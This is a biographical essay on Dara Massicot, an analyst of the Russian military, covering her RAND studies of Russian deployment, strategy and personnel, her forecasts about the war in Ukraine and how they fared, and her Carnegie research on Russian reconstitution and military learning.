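# Dara Massicot: career and work as an analyst of the Russian military

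## Education, the Department of Defense and early research at RAND

Dara Massicot is an American analyst of the Russian armed forces and a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. She previously worked at the US Department of Defense and then at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its defence work for the US military.

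Her field is military capability analysis, the assessment of what an armed force can do based on its equipment, people, training, doctrine (its official ideas about how to fight) and past operations. Analysts often start from an order of battle, which is a list of a military's units with their locations, equipment and personnel. The list alone tends to overstate a military's strength. *Russia's Limit of Advance* (Connable, Doll and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study that Massicot co-wrote, measured Russian strength in battalion tactical groups, units of about 750 soldiers that combine infantry with tanks, artillery and air defence. On paper, an army brigade could form three groups, but it had enough contract soldiers (volunteers who sign up for pay, as opposed to conscripts) for about one and a half, and the team assumed that only one could leave within 48 hours. The whole force could form 215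 groups on paper, far more than Russia could have deployed at short notice. Even a good count measures only capability, so a forecast also requires a judgement about whether the government intends to use its army.

Analysts inside government can draw on classified material, such as satellite imagery and intercepted communications, and write for officials. Most of their results stay secret, so outsiders can judge Massicot's work only from her time at RAND onward. Think-tank researchers rely mainly on open sources and publish their findings, so readers can check their methods and, later, their predictions. They still depend on clients, however. Pezard (2022), in *U.S. Strategic Competition with Russia*, reviewed 58 RAND reports and found military and informational topics overrepresented, partly because of what sponsors required. RAND also does classified research, and the Wilson Center's *Dara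 Massicot*, a biography from her RAND years, lists support to US war planning among her areas of interest.

### Studies and posts

As a teenager, Massicot persuaded her high school to let her take Russian classes at a nearby university. She began studying Russia in the late 1990s. In RAND's *Russia's Ambitions and the War in Ukraine* (2022), she recalled that the usual account at the time described the Cold War as over and Russia as beaten, but that Russians did not see themselves that way.

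Massicot holds two bachelor's degrees from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, one in Russian language and literature and one in peace, war and defense. She also holds a master's degree in national security and strategic studies from the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where she attended the College of Naval Command and Staff. She was a senior analyst for Russian military capabilities at the Department of Defense, according to her current official biography, Carnegie Endowment's *Dara Massicot*. An older version, in NSI's *Russian Grand Strategy* (2021), lists her area as Russian military "strategy and capabilities". Neither version lists the agency within the department that employed her.

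Massicot's published biographies contain no dates for her degrees, her government service or her arrival at RAND. There is only indirect evidence of when she joined RAND. In 2019 it published *The Future of the Russian Military*, a study by Andrew Radin and twelve co-authors, including Massicot, so she had very probably joined by then. She was a senior policy researcher at RAND, and by October 2021 she was also an adjunct professor in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program.

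In her June 2022 interview with RAND, Massicot said her goal had always been "to accurately forecast what the Russian military is doing" and to work out what it means for the United States. In her view, the Russian military was never weak or irrelevant, but it was no longer the Soviet war machine. Forecasting is riskier than description because events can prove a forecast wrong. Massicot had warned of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine beforehand, but the interview took place four months after it began, so the research that she and her colleagues completed before February 2022 is better evidence of what they could see in advance.

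### Moving and supplying an army

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and sent forces to Syria in 2015, the US Army sponsored RAND research into how far and how fast Russia could deploy a capable ground force. A team led by Ben Connable did the research between 2016 and 2018, and RAND published *Russia's Limit of Advance* in July 2020. Massicot was the fourth of nine authors. As with her other RAND reports, which were also written by teams, an outsider cannot tell which findings were hers.

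Connable and colleagues began by collecting Soviet and Russian ground deployments since 1945 that involved at least 1,000 troops and went beyond peacetime advising. Their main variable was distance from Russia. They called a deployment "border" if it went to an adjacent country, "near" if it went one country further or less than 500 kilometres across a narrow body of water, and "far" if it went beyond that. They then used public data to build an order of battle and what they called a deployment calculator, a set of simple formulas. The formulas give the number of aircraft, ships or trains needed to move a given force along a given route and the number of days the journey takes, allowing for repeat trips where Russia has too few vehicles or vessels.

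They applied it to invented crises in Kazakhstan, the Kuril Islands, Tajikistan, Serbia, Syria and Venezuela. Ten battalion tactical groups could reach Kazakhstan, mostly by rail, in about a week. Four groups bound for the Kurils, the island chain north of Japan, would need about 60 days if Russia used only military ships, because the few available would have to make repeated trips. With civilian ships, the move would take five or six days. Deploying to Syria would take 32 days with military ships alone and about eight with civilian ships. Speed therefore depended heavily on civilian transport, despite drawbacks such as crews who may never have worked under fire and holds that do not suit every military vehicle.

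Russia's losses after the Soviet collapse explain much of this. In 1992 its military had more than 500 transport aircraft, able to lift 29,630 metric tons; by 2017 it had just over 100, able to lift 6,240. The transport and amphibious fleet shrank from just over 80 ships, with room for 603 tanks, to fewer than 20, with room for 203. The team judged that Russia could readily supply a reinforced army (a formation of several brigades or divisions) along its border, a reinforced brigade in a near deployment and barely a reinforced battalion in a far one. Their main conclusion was that Russian ground forces had a sharply limited range, and that analysts should not take their strength close to home as evidence that they could operate worldwide.

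The study has limited bearing on Ukraine. The team sketched a seventh scenario, in which Russia seized and annexed parts of Ukraine, but it involved too many forces for a precise calculation. Ukraine also borders Russia, and Connable and colleagues rated Russian road, rail and short-range air movement from the western and southern military districts as rapid and efficient. Their calculator measured whether a force could arrive but left out most of the supplies it would need afterwards, and they said that fighting at the far end would require a separate analysis. A reader in 2021 could have learned from the study why Russia would struggle in Venezuela, but not that Russian columns might run into supply trouble close to their own border.

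### Aims and means

*Russian grand strategy* (Charap, Massicot and colleagues, 2021) examines the broader question of whether Russia's declared strategy matches its actions. Grand strategy here means the logic that connects a state's lasting interests with the threats it sees and the tools it uses. Samuel Charap, a political scientist at RAND, was the lead author, and Massicot was the second of eight. IERES's announcement of a talk at George Washington University, also titled *Russian Grand Strategy*, lists the two as the principal authors, so this report probably reflects her thinking more closely than the deployment study does. The US Army again sponsored the research.

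The team read official strategy documents and leaders' statements, did interviews in Moscow, and chose six elements of the declared strategy that they could test against Russia's behaviour. Some were political, such as Russia's role among its neighbours and its turn towards non-Western powers. Two were directly military, covering the kind of war Russia expected to fight and how much capacity it needed for sending forces far abroad.

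Russia's declared strategy was generally a reliable predictor of its actions, according to the summary in Euromaidan Press' *What is Russia's real grand strategy?* (2021). In the Wilson Center's *Russian Grand Strategy*, a record of a discussion with her and Charap, Massicot said the team had looked for a "shadow strategy" and had not found one in the evidence. Some Russia-watchers hold that the Kremlin follows such a hidden plan and that the official documents are a cover for it. Massicot saw Russia's disinformation campaigns and covert operations as serving goals that the documents state openly.

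The clearest mismatch between Russia's declared strategy and its military planning concerned the future of war. The strategy emphasised what Russian strategists call non-contact warfare: long-range precision missiles, attacks on networks and disruption behind enemy lines, with aerospace as the decisive domain. They considered a large ground clash in the style of the Second World War increasingly unlikely. Russia organised its forces more or less accordingly until 2014, when the war in eastern Ukraine brought large-scale ground warfare back into its force planning. Charap and colleagues found that decisions about where to station forces and what to buy fitted the declared strategy less and less after that.

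Money was the other constraint. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of the findings, Moscow saw threats on so many fronts that it would not accept risk on any of them, though its own strategy called for setting priorities. Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Syria, developing hypersonic weapons and modernising its nuclear and conventional forces, while the authors expected its military spending to stagnate through 2021. They doubted that the Russian military could excel at so much at once.

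In a talk in October 2021, Massicot said that Russia's build-up along its borders showed it was willing to use force to coerce a region it still regarded as its own. NSI's summary of the talk adds that Russia was unlikely to build forces able to endure a long war with another major power. Eight months later, in the RAND interview, she said that Russia did not have a force structured for a large land invasion of one of the biggest countries on the continent. This is compatible with the earlier statement but more specific, and she said it after the invasion had gone badly. The 2021 report also concluded that Russia used coercion to keep neighbours out of rival blocs, not to impose total control. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the drive on Kyiv in 2022.

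### Contract soldiers and conscripts

The deployment study described conscripts as a limit on Russian power. They served for only twelve months, learned their jobs imperfectly, and were politically awkward to send abroad because the public was sensitive to their deaths. In the Wilson Center discussion, Massicot said that the mix of contract soldiers and conscripts in the same force was one of the things that made it hard to use far from home.

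A third RAND team examined the subject at length in *Russian Military Personnel Policy and Proficiency* (2023), which traced Russian efforts to recruit, keep and train soldiers from 1991 to 2021. Anika Binnendijk was the lead author and Massicot again the second of eight. US European Command, the American military headquarters for Europe, sponsored the work. The team finished its research in 2021, covering the period up to December of that year, but RAND published the report in 2023, and the print edition is dated 15 November 2023. Before publication, the team added passages, written with hindsight, on Russia's poor performance in Ukraine.

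The Russian military made real but uneven improvements in that period. In the 1990s it had suffered from unpaid wages, brutal hazing and units with too few people to fight. After the 2008 war with Georgia, the government spent heavily on pay and housing, and the number of contract soldiers doubled between 2012 and 2020, according to a Russian deputy defence minister. By 2020 there were about 405,000 contract soldiers and 225,000 conscripts, but Moscow had once planned to have 425,000 contract soldiers by 2017. A typical regiment or brigade had two battalions of contract soldiers for every one of conscripts. Contract soldiers also staffed the battalion tactical groups, the marines and the combat units of the special forces.

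The totals overstate some of the progress. Binnendijk and colleagues noted that the drive to show the Kremlin a higher share of contract soldiers had led to very short first contracts. High turnover among these recruits may have kept many of them from becoming much more skilled than the conscripts they replaced. Russia cut conscript service from two years to one partly to end the cycle of second-year conscripts hazing newcomers. In 2019, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu claimed that hazing had disappeared. In a 2020 poll, 55 per cent of military respondents said they had experienced some form of it in the previous six years.

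Training also improved. Troops now followed two five-month cycles a year, practised more at night and had to meet tougher standards. But Russia still lacked a Western-style corps of sergeants to lead small units and pass on skills, and officers did much of that work. The authors concluded that proficiency varied widely across the force.

The pandemic kept the research team from travelling to Russia for interviews, so it relied on Russian military journals, opinion polls, speeches and academic papers, some of which did not explain how the data had been gathered. New Russian laws announced in September 2021 made researchers inside the country more cautious about what they published on the military. Regardless of survey quality, the written record supported the conclusion that Russian commanders were devoting great effort to political instruction, with formal criteria for grading the "moral-political"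 state of each unit. The team took this as a sign that the leadership might not fully trust its own soldiers, including the growing number who had volunteered.

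## Forecasting and explaining the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2023

### Before the invasion

In early 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, Massicot told The New York Times that their methodical buildup unnerved her. "You know what's coming next and it shows up," she said. RAND quoted the remark in its June 2022 interview, along with her tweet "I wanted to be wrong," which she had posted on the evening of 23 February as the full-scale invasion began.

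By then many others also expected an attack. Western intelligence agencies had seen signs of one since late 2021 and had published their conclusions, partly to deter Russia. According to a report on the site The Republic of Agora (2024), US intelligence and several commentators were surprised instead by Russia's failure to win quickly and Ukraine's effective resistance. Massicot's expectations of how the war would unfold are therefore a harder test of her judgement.

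She had set that out on 19 January 2022 in *Ukraine Needs Help Surviving Airstrikes, Not Just Killing Tanks*, a commentary for the news site Defense One that RAND republished. Western debate then centred on Javelin anti-tank missiles and shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. Massicot thought this overlooked the opening phase. Russian military writing describes a short, intense "initial period of war", in which aircraft and missiles hit air defences, airfields, fuel depots, command posts and power plants before the army is fully committed. The aim is to make the enemy government give in quickly.

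Massicot based her argument on Russia's equipment and combat experience. The air force had newer aircraft and better targeting gear, and 92 per cent of its pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, though little of it against hostile air defences. They had learned to fly above the reach of Stingers. Russia could also fire cruise missiles from ships and bombers at targets more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ukraine had a limited number of Soviet-era air defence systems at a few sites, and she thought Russian strikes could quickly disable them.

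She thought it highly unlikely that Western aid could narrow the gap enough to deter an attack. She advised Ukraine's partners to help it withstand the first strikes by dispersing its air defences, duplicating command centres and sharing live intelligence on Russian flights and missile launches. Longer-range systems such as the American Patriot would be far more useful than Stingers but take months to arrive.

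At a Council on Foreign Relations event in late February 2023, *Foreign Affairs March/April 2023 Issue Launch*, Massicot said she had expected Russia to launch air and missile strikes for days or weeks before committing its army. Russia instead attacked from the air and on the ground at the same time, and she remembered texting colleagues to ask what the Russians were doing.

That departure from doctrine made much of her January analysis wrong. By her later account, anti-tank weapons battered the Russian columns, and Russian aircraft flew low enough for Stingers to hit them. She had described the doctrine correctly but had wrongly assumed that the Kremlin would follow it. Other parts of the commentary were more accurate. American intelligence did help Ukraine prepare to defend Kyiv. Russia did attack the power grid, though only months later, and by January 2023 its strikes had damaged about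 40 per cent of Ukraine's energy infrastructure.

### How the opening attack failed

Massicot gave her fullest explanation in *What Russia Got Wrong* (2023), an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs. It starts with how secretly Vladimir Putin planned the invasion. He worked with a small group of advisers, and most of the armed forces learned of the plan only days or hours beforehand. Units on the border were short of people and supplies, probably because the officers responsible thought the deployment was an exercise. Nobody had coordinated the electronic warfare systems, which jam enemy signals, so Russian troops jammed their own communications as well as Ukraine's.

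Secrecy also kept the plan from people who might have challenged its assumptions. The Kremlin expected, with some grounds, that Ukrainians would put up little resistance and Western help would come too late. In a covert poll by Russian intelligence, only 48 per cent of Ukrainians were ready to defend their country, and President Volodymyr Zelensky's approval rating was below 30 per cent. Russia also had a network of collaborators meant to run a new government. But 84 per cent in the same poll said they would regard Russian troops as occupiers. Massicot argues that the Kremlin saw what it wanted to see.

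Planners who expect little resistance have little reason to invest in force protection, the measures a military takes to protect its troops and equipment. Russia sent in ground troops on the first day, before it had cleared the roads or suppressed Ukrainian units. Columns rushing to meet a timetable outran their supplies. They had too few reconnaissance troops and infantry on foot to detect ambushes, and Ukrainian units confined them to particular routes and shelled them.

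Russia also split its force into too many columns for its size. In 2003 the US-led coalition invaded Iraq with 170,000 troops, mainly along one axis and supported by 863 aircraft. Russia sent at most 190,000 into a country about one and a half times as large and as populous as Iraq, along five routes and without control of the air, according to *Brass tacks*, a May 2024 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Massicot points out that Russia traditionally holds back troops from Siberia and the Far East as a second wave. This time it committed nearly all its professional ground and airborne forces at once.

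The army's difficulties then affected the air force. Russian aircraft had been striking fixed targets and hunting Ukraine's surface-to-air missiles, but within days commanders reassigned them to close air support (attacking enemy troops near one's own), for which they were poorly equipped. Russia lost many helicopters and jets because they flew low, while the Ukrainian missile launchers survived. Russia never gained control of the sky, which Massicot thought should have been one of its main advantages. It then flew so cautiously that a year into the war it had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of its fighter jets, according to the estimate in her Senate testimony, *Russian Military Operations in Ukraine in 2022 and the Year Ahead* (2023).

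The evidence for this account varies in quality. For the diversion of the air force, Massicot could draw on the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank that had done extensive fieldwork in Ukraine. For the Kremlin's planning and beliefs, she relied on newspaper investigations and, at the Council on Foreign Relations, on statements by Russian defectors and prisoners. She noted that this kind of evidence raises ethical problems. Some officers among them said their superiors had told them the invasion would be like Crimea, with perhaps pockets of resistance.

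It is harder to know how Russia would have done with a better plan. In the essay, Massicot suggested that weeks of strikes, a narrower front and a large reserve might have allowed it to overwhelm local groups of Ukrainian air defences. At the Council on Foreign Relations she was more careful, saying that a better plan would not necessarily have reversed the result. No invasion plan could have fixed some of Russia's problems in time. Its missiles often failed, many of its tanks lacked proper protection, and commanders had inflated their headcounts before the war, in some cases to steal the surplus pay.

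### Neglected soldiers and overstretched forces

In *The Russian Military's People Problem*, which Foreign Affairs published on 18 May 2022, Massicot had already argued that the bad logistics, weak force protection and poor leadership all stemmed from the high command's indifference to its own soldiers, and that new equipment could not make up for it. Commanders sent troops through the Chernobyl exclusion zone without protective gear, and some dug positions in heavily irradiated soil. Medics used 44-year-old field dressings. Officers stole so much from care packages that some soldiers told their mothers to stop sending them.

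She argued that this treatment destroyed morale and so reduced fighting power. Some soldiers deserted and left working vehicles in the fields. Others looted shops, and later people's homes. She traced the pattern back to the Soviet war in Afghanistan, when the military did not tell many conscripts that they were going into combat, and to 2014, when it told some families that sons killed in eastern Ukraine had died in training accidents. Her argument is stronger on this history than on 2022, for which she relied mostly on individual stories and on some phone calls that Ukrainian intelligence intercepted and chose to release. These show what kinds of abuse occurred but not how common they were.

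She predicted from this that the 190,000 troops, with nobody ready to relieve them, would fight to exhaustion unless the Kremlin declared a mass mobilization. This was close to what happened. An appeal for volunteers in early summer brought in far too few, and in September, after the Russian front in the Kharkiv region collapsed, Putin ordered a partial mobilization of 300,000 men. Massicot also warned, more tentatively, that men who would otherwise have joined the professional force might stop signing up. Russia kept finding recruits, but by mid-2023 it had to offer them at least 200,000 rubles a month, three times the average wage.

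In her second essay, *Russia's Repeat Failures* (August 2022), Massicot argued that Russia had begun the war by attempting more operations than its forces could sustain and was about to repeat the mistake. It was preparing to annex Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, and holding these four Ukrainian regions would take a great deal of manpower and armour while the front lines were still contested and partisans were attacking in the rear. Russia had already lost its most advanced equipment and tens of thousands of soldiers, many of them well trained, and she did not think its improvised replacements would be effective.

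She was soon proved right about the overstretch. When Putin signed the annexation laws on 5 October, Ukrainian troops were advancing in Kherson and Donetsk, two of the regions he was claiming, as Fortune (2022) reported. In November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson. But Massicot had misjudged Ukraine. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, Aug. 8-15, 2022* (2022) summarised her as believing that Ukraine might have lost too many troops for new large offensives, yet within weeks it mounted one in the Kharkiv region that broke the Russian line. The partial mobilization then made her assessment of Russia's forces out of date, because her essay had judged those it had in August, before the 300,000 mobilized troops arrived.

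*What Russia Got Wrong* is as much about Russia's recovery as about its failures. In May 2022 Ukrainian fire destroyed a Russian battalion tactical group trying to cross the Donets River. Six months later, thousands of Russian troops withdrew across the Dnieper under artillery fire with comparatively little trouble, partly because commanders had planned the move better. After HIMARS, truck-mounted American rocket launchers, devastated Russian depots in the summer, Russia moved command posts and many supplies out of range. It learned to jam Ukrainian communications without jamming its own. Its air force began using cheap drones and empty Soviet-era missiles to wear down Ukraine's air defences instead of risking pilots. In Massicot's view, the leadership also adapted by fixing the command structure, and Putin scaled down his aims and began preparing Russians for a long war.

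Massicot doubted that this would be enough. Russia had made it a crime to publish assessments of combat deaths or forecasts of the war, which made it harder for the Kremlin to learn what was going wrong. In January 2023 Putin demoted General Sergey Surovikin, who had organised the more competent defence, in favour of Valeriy Gerasimov, who had overseen the original invasion plan.

### What the specialists had missed

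The failed invasion embarrassed many people in Massicot's field. In May 2022 she joined a War on the Rocks podcast discussion of what specialists had got wrong and right. She appeared with Michael Kofman of the research organisation CNA, a fellow specialist, and two generalists, Chris Dougherty of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Gian Gentile of RAND. *What the Experts Got Wrong (And Right) About Russian Military Power* (2022), CNAS's notice for the episode, starts from the premise that many observers had overestimated Russia's performance and underestimated Ukraine's, and that specialists on the Russian military were prominent among them.

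One explanation is that analysts focused on the wrong things. Klare (2022), in *Putin's Miscalculation Should Be a Lesson to the US*, criticised judging armies by the "balance of forces", a comparison of each side's tanks, planes, missiles and formations. ECFR's *Brass tacks* argued more broadly that analysts had paid too much attention to weapons, technology, doctrine and training, and too little to morale, skills and leadership, which are hard to measure. Many had also taken Russia's annual exercises, which the military showed to foreign observers, as proof that it could handle large mechanised operations.

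According to World Politics Review, similar estimates of Russian strength informed NATO's decision in the late 2010s to station more troops in the Baltic states. The same article quotes Bettina Renz, who systematically reviewed the pre-2022 assessments and considered their misjudgement of Russian strength "hardly unique" in military history.

In *What Russia Got Wrong*, Massicot first replied that the failures did not shock many of the experts who follow the Russian military. She wrote that they knew its structure was ill suited to sending 190,000 people into a large neighbouring country along several lines of advance, and were astonished when the Kremlin ordered it to do so. The RAND research partly supports her. The grand strategy team had found that Russia lacked a force built for such an invasion, and Binnendijk and colleagues had documented the uneven quality of Russian military personnel.

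The RAND research had identified weaknesses in the Russian army, but they had little influence on Massicot's public forecast before the invasion. In her January 2022 commentary she wrote of "overwhelming Russian military advantage" and credited a decade of reform with moving Russia beyond the disorder of its 2008 war in Georgia. Her only clear reservation was that Russian pilots were inexperienced against air defences. She did not mention supply, understrength units or morale.

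Massicot later described the common pre-war view as conditional, holding that Ukraine would struggle to last long if Russia used its advantages wisely. Russia did not, so the war never tested that claim. But such a forecast leaves out how well a government will use its army, which made much of the difference in 2022.

Her second reply partly answers the criticism. She would keep the standard measures, such as force structure, weapon specifications and training quality, while accepting that they do not necessarily predict performance. She also thinks analysts need better ways to measure a military's culture, corruption, will to fight and ability to learn, but she did not propose a method. *Brass tacks* offers one, borrowed from the political scientist Risa Brooks, in which analysts rate a military on its integration, responsiveness, skill and quality and look for the causes in its relations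 with civilian leaders. In early 2023 Massicot worried that the West, having overestimated Russia before the invasion, could now underestimate it.

### Forecasts for 2023 and after

Russia was on the offensive again when Massicot spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations. She compared its army to a car with a blown transmission, which will not shift into a higher gear however hard the driver presses the pedal. The troops were hastily trained, much of the equipment was old, and she saw no fresh battalions waiting in Russia to break through. She said the offensive was "about all they can do" with the men called up so far. She ruled out another large push, perhaps to take Kharkiv, for the time being, and another attempt on Kyiv for years.

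Her written Senate testimony from the same week was a little more guarded. She wrote that another attack on the Kharkiv region would be "difficult" without a further call-up and more equipment from storage. At the hearing, she said Russia would be unable to mount large incursions for several years, but she expected incremental gains in Donetsk and Luhansk (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2023).

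Later events have supported these judgements. Russia took the ruined city of Bakhmut in Donetsk in May 2023 and little else that spring. A year later it attacked north of Kharkiv but gained only a strip of land near the border, and NATO's top commander in Europe said Russia lacked the numbers for a strategic breakthrough. Russia made no second ground attack on Kyiv from 2023 through 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, has since concluded that Russia could not capture the rest of Donetsk without weakening its efforts elsewhere, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's army can't sustain multi-pronged offensives due to manpower and equipment strain*.

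Massicot was also cautious about Ukraine's coming counteroffensive, when some Ukrainians spoke of advancing to Crimea. Russia no longer had the thin, depleted units that had made Ukraine's success at Kharkiv possible. It had filled the gaps with poorly trained men, but "it does add up", she said. Russia was also laying minefields and digging trenches in Zaporizhzhia to protect its land corridor to Crimea. She said Ukraine might cut the corridor, but Crimea itself would be among the hardest objectives. Ukraine did not cut the corridor in 2023. Massicot later wrote in *How Russia Recovered* that the Ukrainian offensives had failed and Russia had resumed a slow advance.

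At the Senate hearing, Massicot answered a question about the Wagner Group, the mercenary force led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was then publicly criticizing Russia's military leadership. She said that Prigozhin was misreading warnings from dangerous people and that his future did not look bright. He led a mutiny in June 2023 and died in a plane crash that August.

Massicot was less accurate about manpower. At the Council on Foreign Relations she said Russia would have to mobilise again the following year, either in another large wave or through a steady, politically safer call-up to replace casualties. In mid-2023 she still thought large-scale forced recruitment would probably be necessary. The Kremlin did find a steady supply of replacements, but mainly by paying volunteers, and ordered no second mass call-up in 2023 or 2024.

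Massicot returned to the treatment of soldiers in a mid-2023 essay for The Economist, *Dara Massicot believes that Russia faces twin personnel crises*. The partial mobilization decree had barred almost all troops from leaving the service, and she expected many officers and professional soldiers to resign once the Kremlin lifted that rule. She also predicted a "Ukraine Syndrome" among traumatised veterans, worse than what followed the wars in Afghanistan and Chechnya, because an estimated 97 per cent of army and airborne personnel had been deployed. Russian psychologists thought more than 100,000 veterans would need professional help. The country had ten veterans' hospitals, and the only one that focused on psychiatric rehabilitation had 32 beds.

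Massicot's forecast of resignations cannot be tested while soldiers are still forbidden to leave. Garner (2025) reported that returning soldiers had killed or seriously injured at least 500 civilians since the full-scale invasion began. This early evidence fits her warning about veterans' violence at home, but a count of victims does not show how many veterans are traumatised, and most of the army had not yet returned.

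## Research at Carnegie on Russian recovery and adaptation, 2023 to 2026

Massicot was still at RAND in late February 2023, when she spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations and testified to the Senate. By 26 January 2024 she was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, according to the author note to *Hold, Build, and Strike* (Kofman, Lee and Massicot, 2024), an article for the website War on the Rocks. Her Carnegie biography has no joining date. Michael Kofman, her fellow specialist on the 2022 podcast, also moved to Carnegie, from CNA, and the two have often worked on the same questions since.

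### A plan for Ukraine after the 2023 offensive

Massicot, Kofman and Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute wrote *Hold, Build, and Strike* after Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed. Ukrainian artillery was so short of ammunition that some guns near Bakhmut were receiving only smoke shells. The three advised Ukraine to forgo major attacks in 2024 and prepare for a new offensive in 2025.

They based their advice on what they thought had gone wrong. Ukraine had fired about 225,000 shells a month that summer, more than twice its rate of the previous winter, and still had no decisive advantage in firepower. Its brigades could attack with only two or three reinforced companies at a time, too few to exploit a gap in the Russian lines. They also lacked the means to breach prepared defences or fend off attack helicopters. The next attempt would be harder, because the extra shells had depended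 on a South Korean transfer that was unlikely to happen again, while Russia would be able to keep firing 10,000 or more shells a day by 2025.

"Hold" meant fortifying a front of nearly 1,000 kilometres so that Ukraine could defend it with less ammunition and rest its best units. Russia had engineering brigades to dig its defences, whereas each Ukrainian combat brigade had to dig its own. "Build" meant recruiting younger soldiers, training brigade staffs and producing drones to partly offset the shortage of shells. Kofman and colleagues also suggested adding new battalions to experienced brigades instead of forming new brigades. "Strike" meant long-range attacks on air bases, the Black Sea Fleet and infrastructure, with fewer Western restrictions on the missiles Ukraine could use. Kofman and colleagues warned that these strikes could not replace a ground offensive.

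No such offensive followed in 2025, and that October Massicot was writing about slow Russian gains in the Donbas. The plan was conditional on sustained Western support and hard political choices in Kyiv, so the outcome does not show whether it could have worked. But it also relied on the assumption that a well-prepared army could still break through on the ground, and Massicot's later assessments make that doubtful. By August 2026 she thought that drones had almost ended armoured manoeuvre for both sides.

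### Rebuilding the Russian army by 2030

In September 2024, Carnegie published Massicot's *Russian Military Reconstitution*, a paper on how far Russia could rebuild its forces by 2030. The Russia Strategic Initiative, an organisation within the US Department of Defense, sponsored the research. Richard Connolly wrote the section on finance.

Massicot defines reconstitution as the process by which a damaged force regains enough combat capability to carry out missions. It is a matter of degree, and comparing the number of soldiers and tanks with pre-war totals is not enough to measure it. Under Russian doctrine, an artillery unit that has lost guns can still count as combat-capable if it delivers the required rate of fire. In early 2024, senior American officials said the Russian military was almost fully reconstituted. Massicot took them to mean it had regained enough capability to keep fighting,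 not that it again resembled the force of 2022.

On this definition, when Russia will be ready depends on the operation in question. Massicot gave three examples: a limited operation in a neighbouring country outside NATO, a second attempt to conquer Ukraine, and a large war against NATO. She did not estimate how big a force each would take, so her paper gives no date by which Russia would be dangerous. Kofman (2026) quoted her definition in *The Next Russia Threat*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, and suggested that NATO members disagree about timelines partly because they have different scenarios in mind.

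The army had by far the most to rebuild. By April 2024, analysts using photographs and video had confirmed the loss of 2,500 to 2,900 tanks, roughly as many as Russia had in active service before the full-scale invasion. The air force had lost a far smaller share of its aircraft. The most damaging personnel losses for the future were among junior officers. Massicot calculated from funeral notices and captured unit rosters that Russia had lost as many lieutenants as ten divisions or brigades would normally have. Lieutenants lead platoons, and Russia was coming to rely on small assault groups. Russia responded by cutting cadet training from four years to three. It mostly did not call up reserve lieutenants, because the military has long looked down on officers who trained at civilian universities and never held a command.

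Russia could find it as hard to keep soldiers after the war as to replace the dead. A new recruit in 2024 earned about 2.5 million rubles a year, compared with 300,000 to 400,000 for a contract soldier before the war. Troops still could not resign. Sergei Shoigu, defence minister until May 2024, wanted about 700,000 contract soldiers, compared with a pre-war target of 425,000.

Russian industry was replacing equipment mainly by repairing old stock. Western think tanks estimated that three-quarters of what reached the front was refurbished. Russia restored between 30 and 77 tanks a month and built about 20 new ones, while losing 50 to 70. Massicot warned that at early 2024 loss rates, some types of Soviet-era equipment might run out in 2026. The factories could not easily switch to building new tanks, because the same plants handled repairs, new production and exports, and retooling them would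 have meant stopping work during the war.

Connolly thought Russia was limited more by its supply of workers and machinery than by money. It could probably sustain military spending of 6 to 7 per cent of GDP until 2030, but it had about 4.8 million unfilled jobs and was investing too little in new factories. Mobilising the whole economy might cost up to 20 trillion rubles a year, and military procurement would then take up to 15 per cent of manufacturing output, more than in the late Soviet Union.

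This left the Kremlin with two main options. To rebuild quickly, it would have to mobilise more of the economy, for example by building or converting factories, and could let women take defence jobs that the labour code now bars them from. Alternatively, it could keep production near 2024 levels, perhaps raising it gradually, and rely on old equipment in the meantime. Massicot thought this slower course would probably be feasible only if the war froze or ended. She also considered a compromise in which Russia kept about a million people on active duty and maintained a large, combat-experienced reserve, much as the late Soviet Union had done. She did not say which course was most likely, because Russia's leaders had not decided and reliable data were getting scarcer.

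By mid-2026 Russia was still fighting without having fully mobilised its economy, and it had not run out of armour. Kofman estimated that it had as many armoured vehicles as in 2022 or slightly more, though they were less modern. One likely reason is that it now attacks mostly with small groups of infantry, which exposes fewer vehicles. His account otherwise supports much of the 2024 paper. Production had levelled off after an initial surge, and Russia was using up Soviet stocks that it could not easily replace. The economy had done worse than the forecasts Connolly cited, with growth stalling from 2025.

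As Massicot had said, drones were the exception to the plateau, but their output rose far beyond the plans she reported. In 2024 the factory at Alabuga aimed to make 6,000 to 10,000 Geran-2 drones a year. According to Kofman, Russia made more than 70,000 large one-way attack drones of all types in 2025.

### How the Russian military learns

In the 2024 paper, Massicot also briefly discussed how Russia would learn from the war. She described a seven-year Soviet programme after the Second World War, in which the General Staff collected orders and interviews, analysed them and taught the results to the rest of the army. She expected a similar programme after the war in Ukraine. For the time being, she wrote, Russia had no comprehensive centre for lessons learned, and its changes were likely to remain mostly short-term and technical.

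By contrast, she argued in *How Russia Recovered*, an essay Foreign Affairs published in October 2025, that by early 2023 Moscow had already built a complex system for learning that included the army, universities and the defence industry. The two accounts can both be true, since a network of bodies is not a single centre and she still expected the deepest review to come after the war. But her paper a year earlier had given little attention to a system she now described as well established. In a Carnegie discussion in April 2026, *The Future of Russian Power* (Hoffman, Rumer and colleagues, 2026), she said that the Russians had been "pretty quiet about" it, which may partly explain the difference.

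Massicot distinguishes this kind of learning from adaptation at the front. Soldiers who weld extra armour onto a vehicle and share the idea on social media have adapted, but the army can lose the lesson unless someone records it and passes it on. In her account, the militaries that learn best acquire combat experience, analyse it, recommend changes, spread the recommendations through the force and carry them out.

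In 2022 the Russian military sent staff officers and researchers to command posts at the front. They studied battles, read commanders' logs and interviewed troops. Their reports went to the wartime headquarters in Rostov, the General Staff, military academies and defence firms. At the April discussion Massicot said one reason for having observers on the spot is that Russian officers do not always write bad news in the command log.

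More than 20 commissions in Moscow are now implementing the recommendations. The military spreads them through bulletins, workshops and conferences, including one in 2023 at which soldiers and specialists revised artillery tactics to make use of drones. It made more than 450 interim changes to its combat manuals in three years, but that figure does not measure the quality of the changes or how many units follow them.

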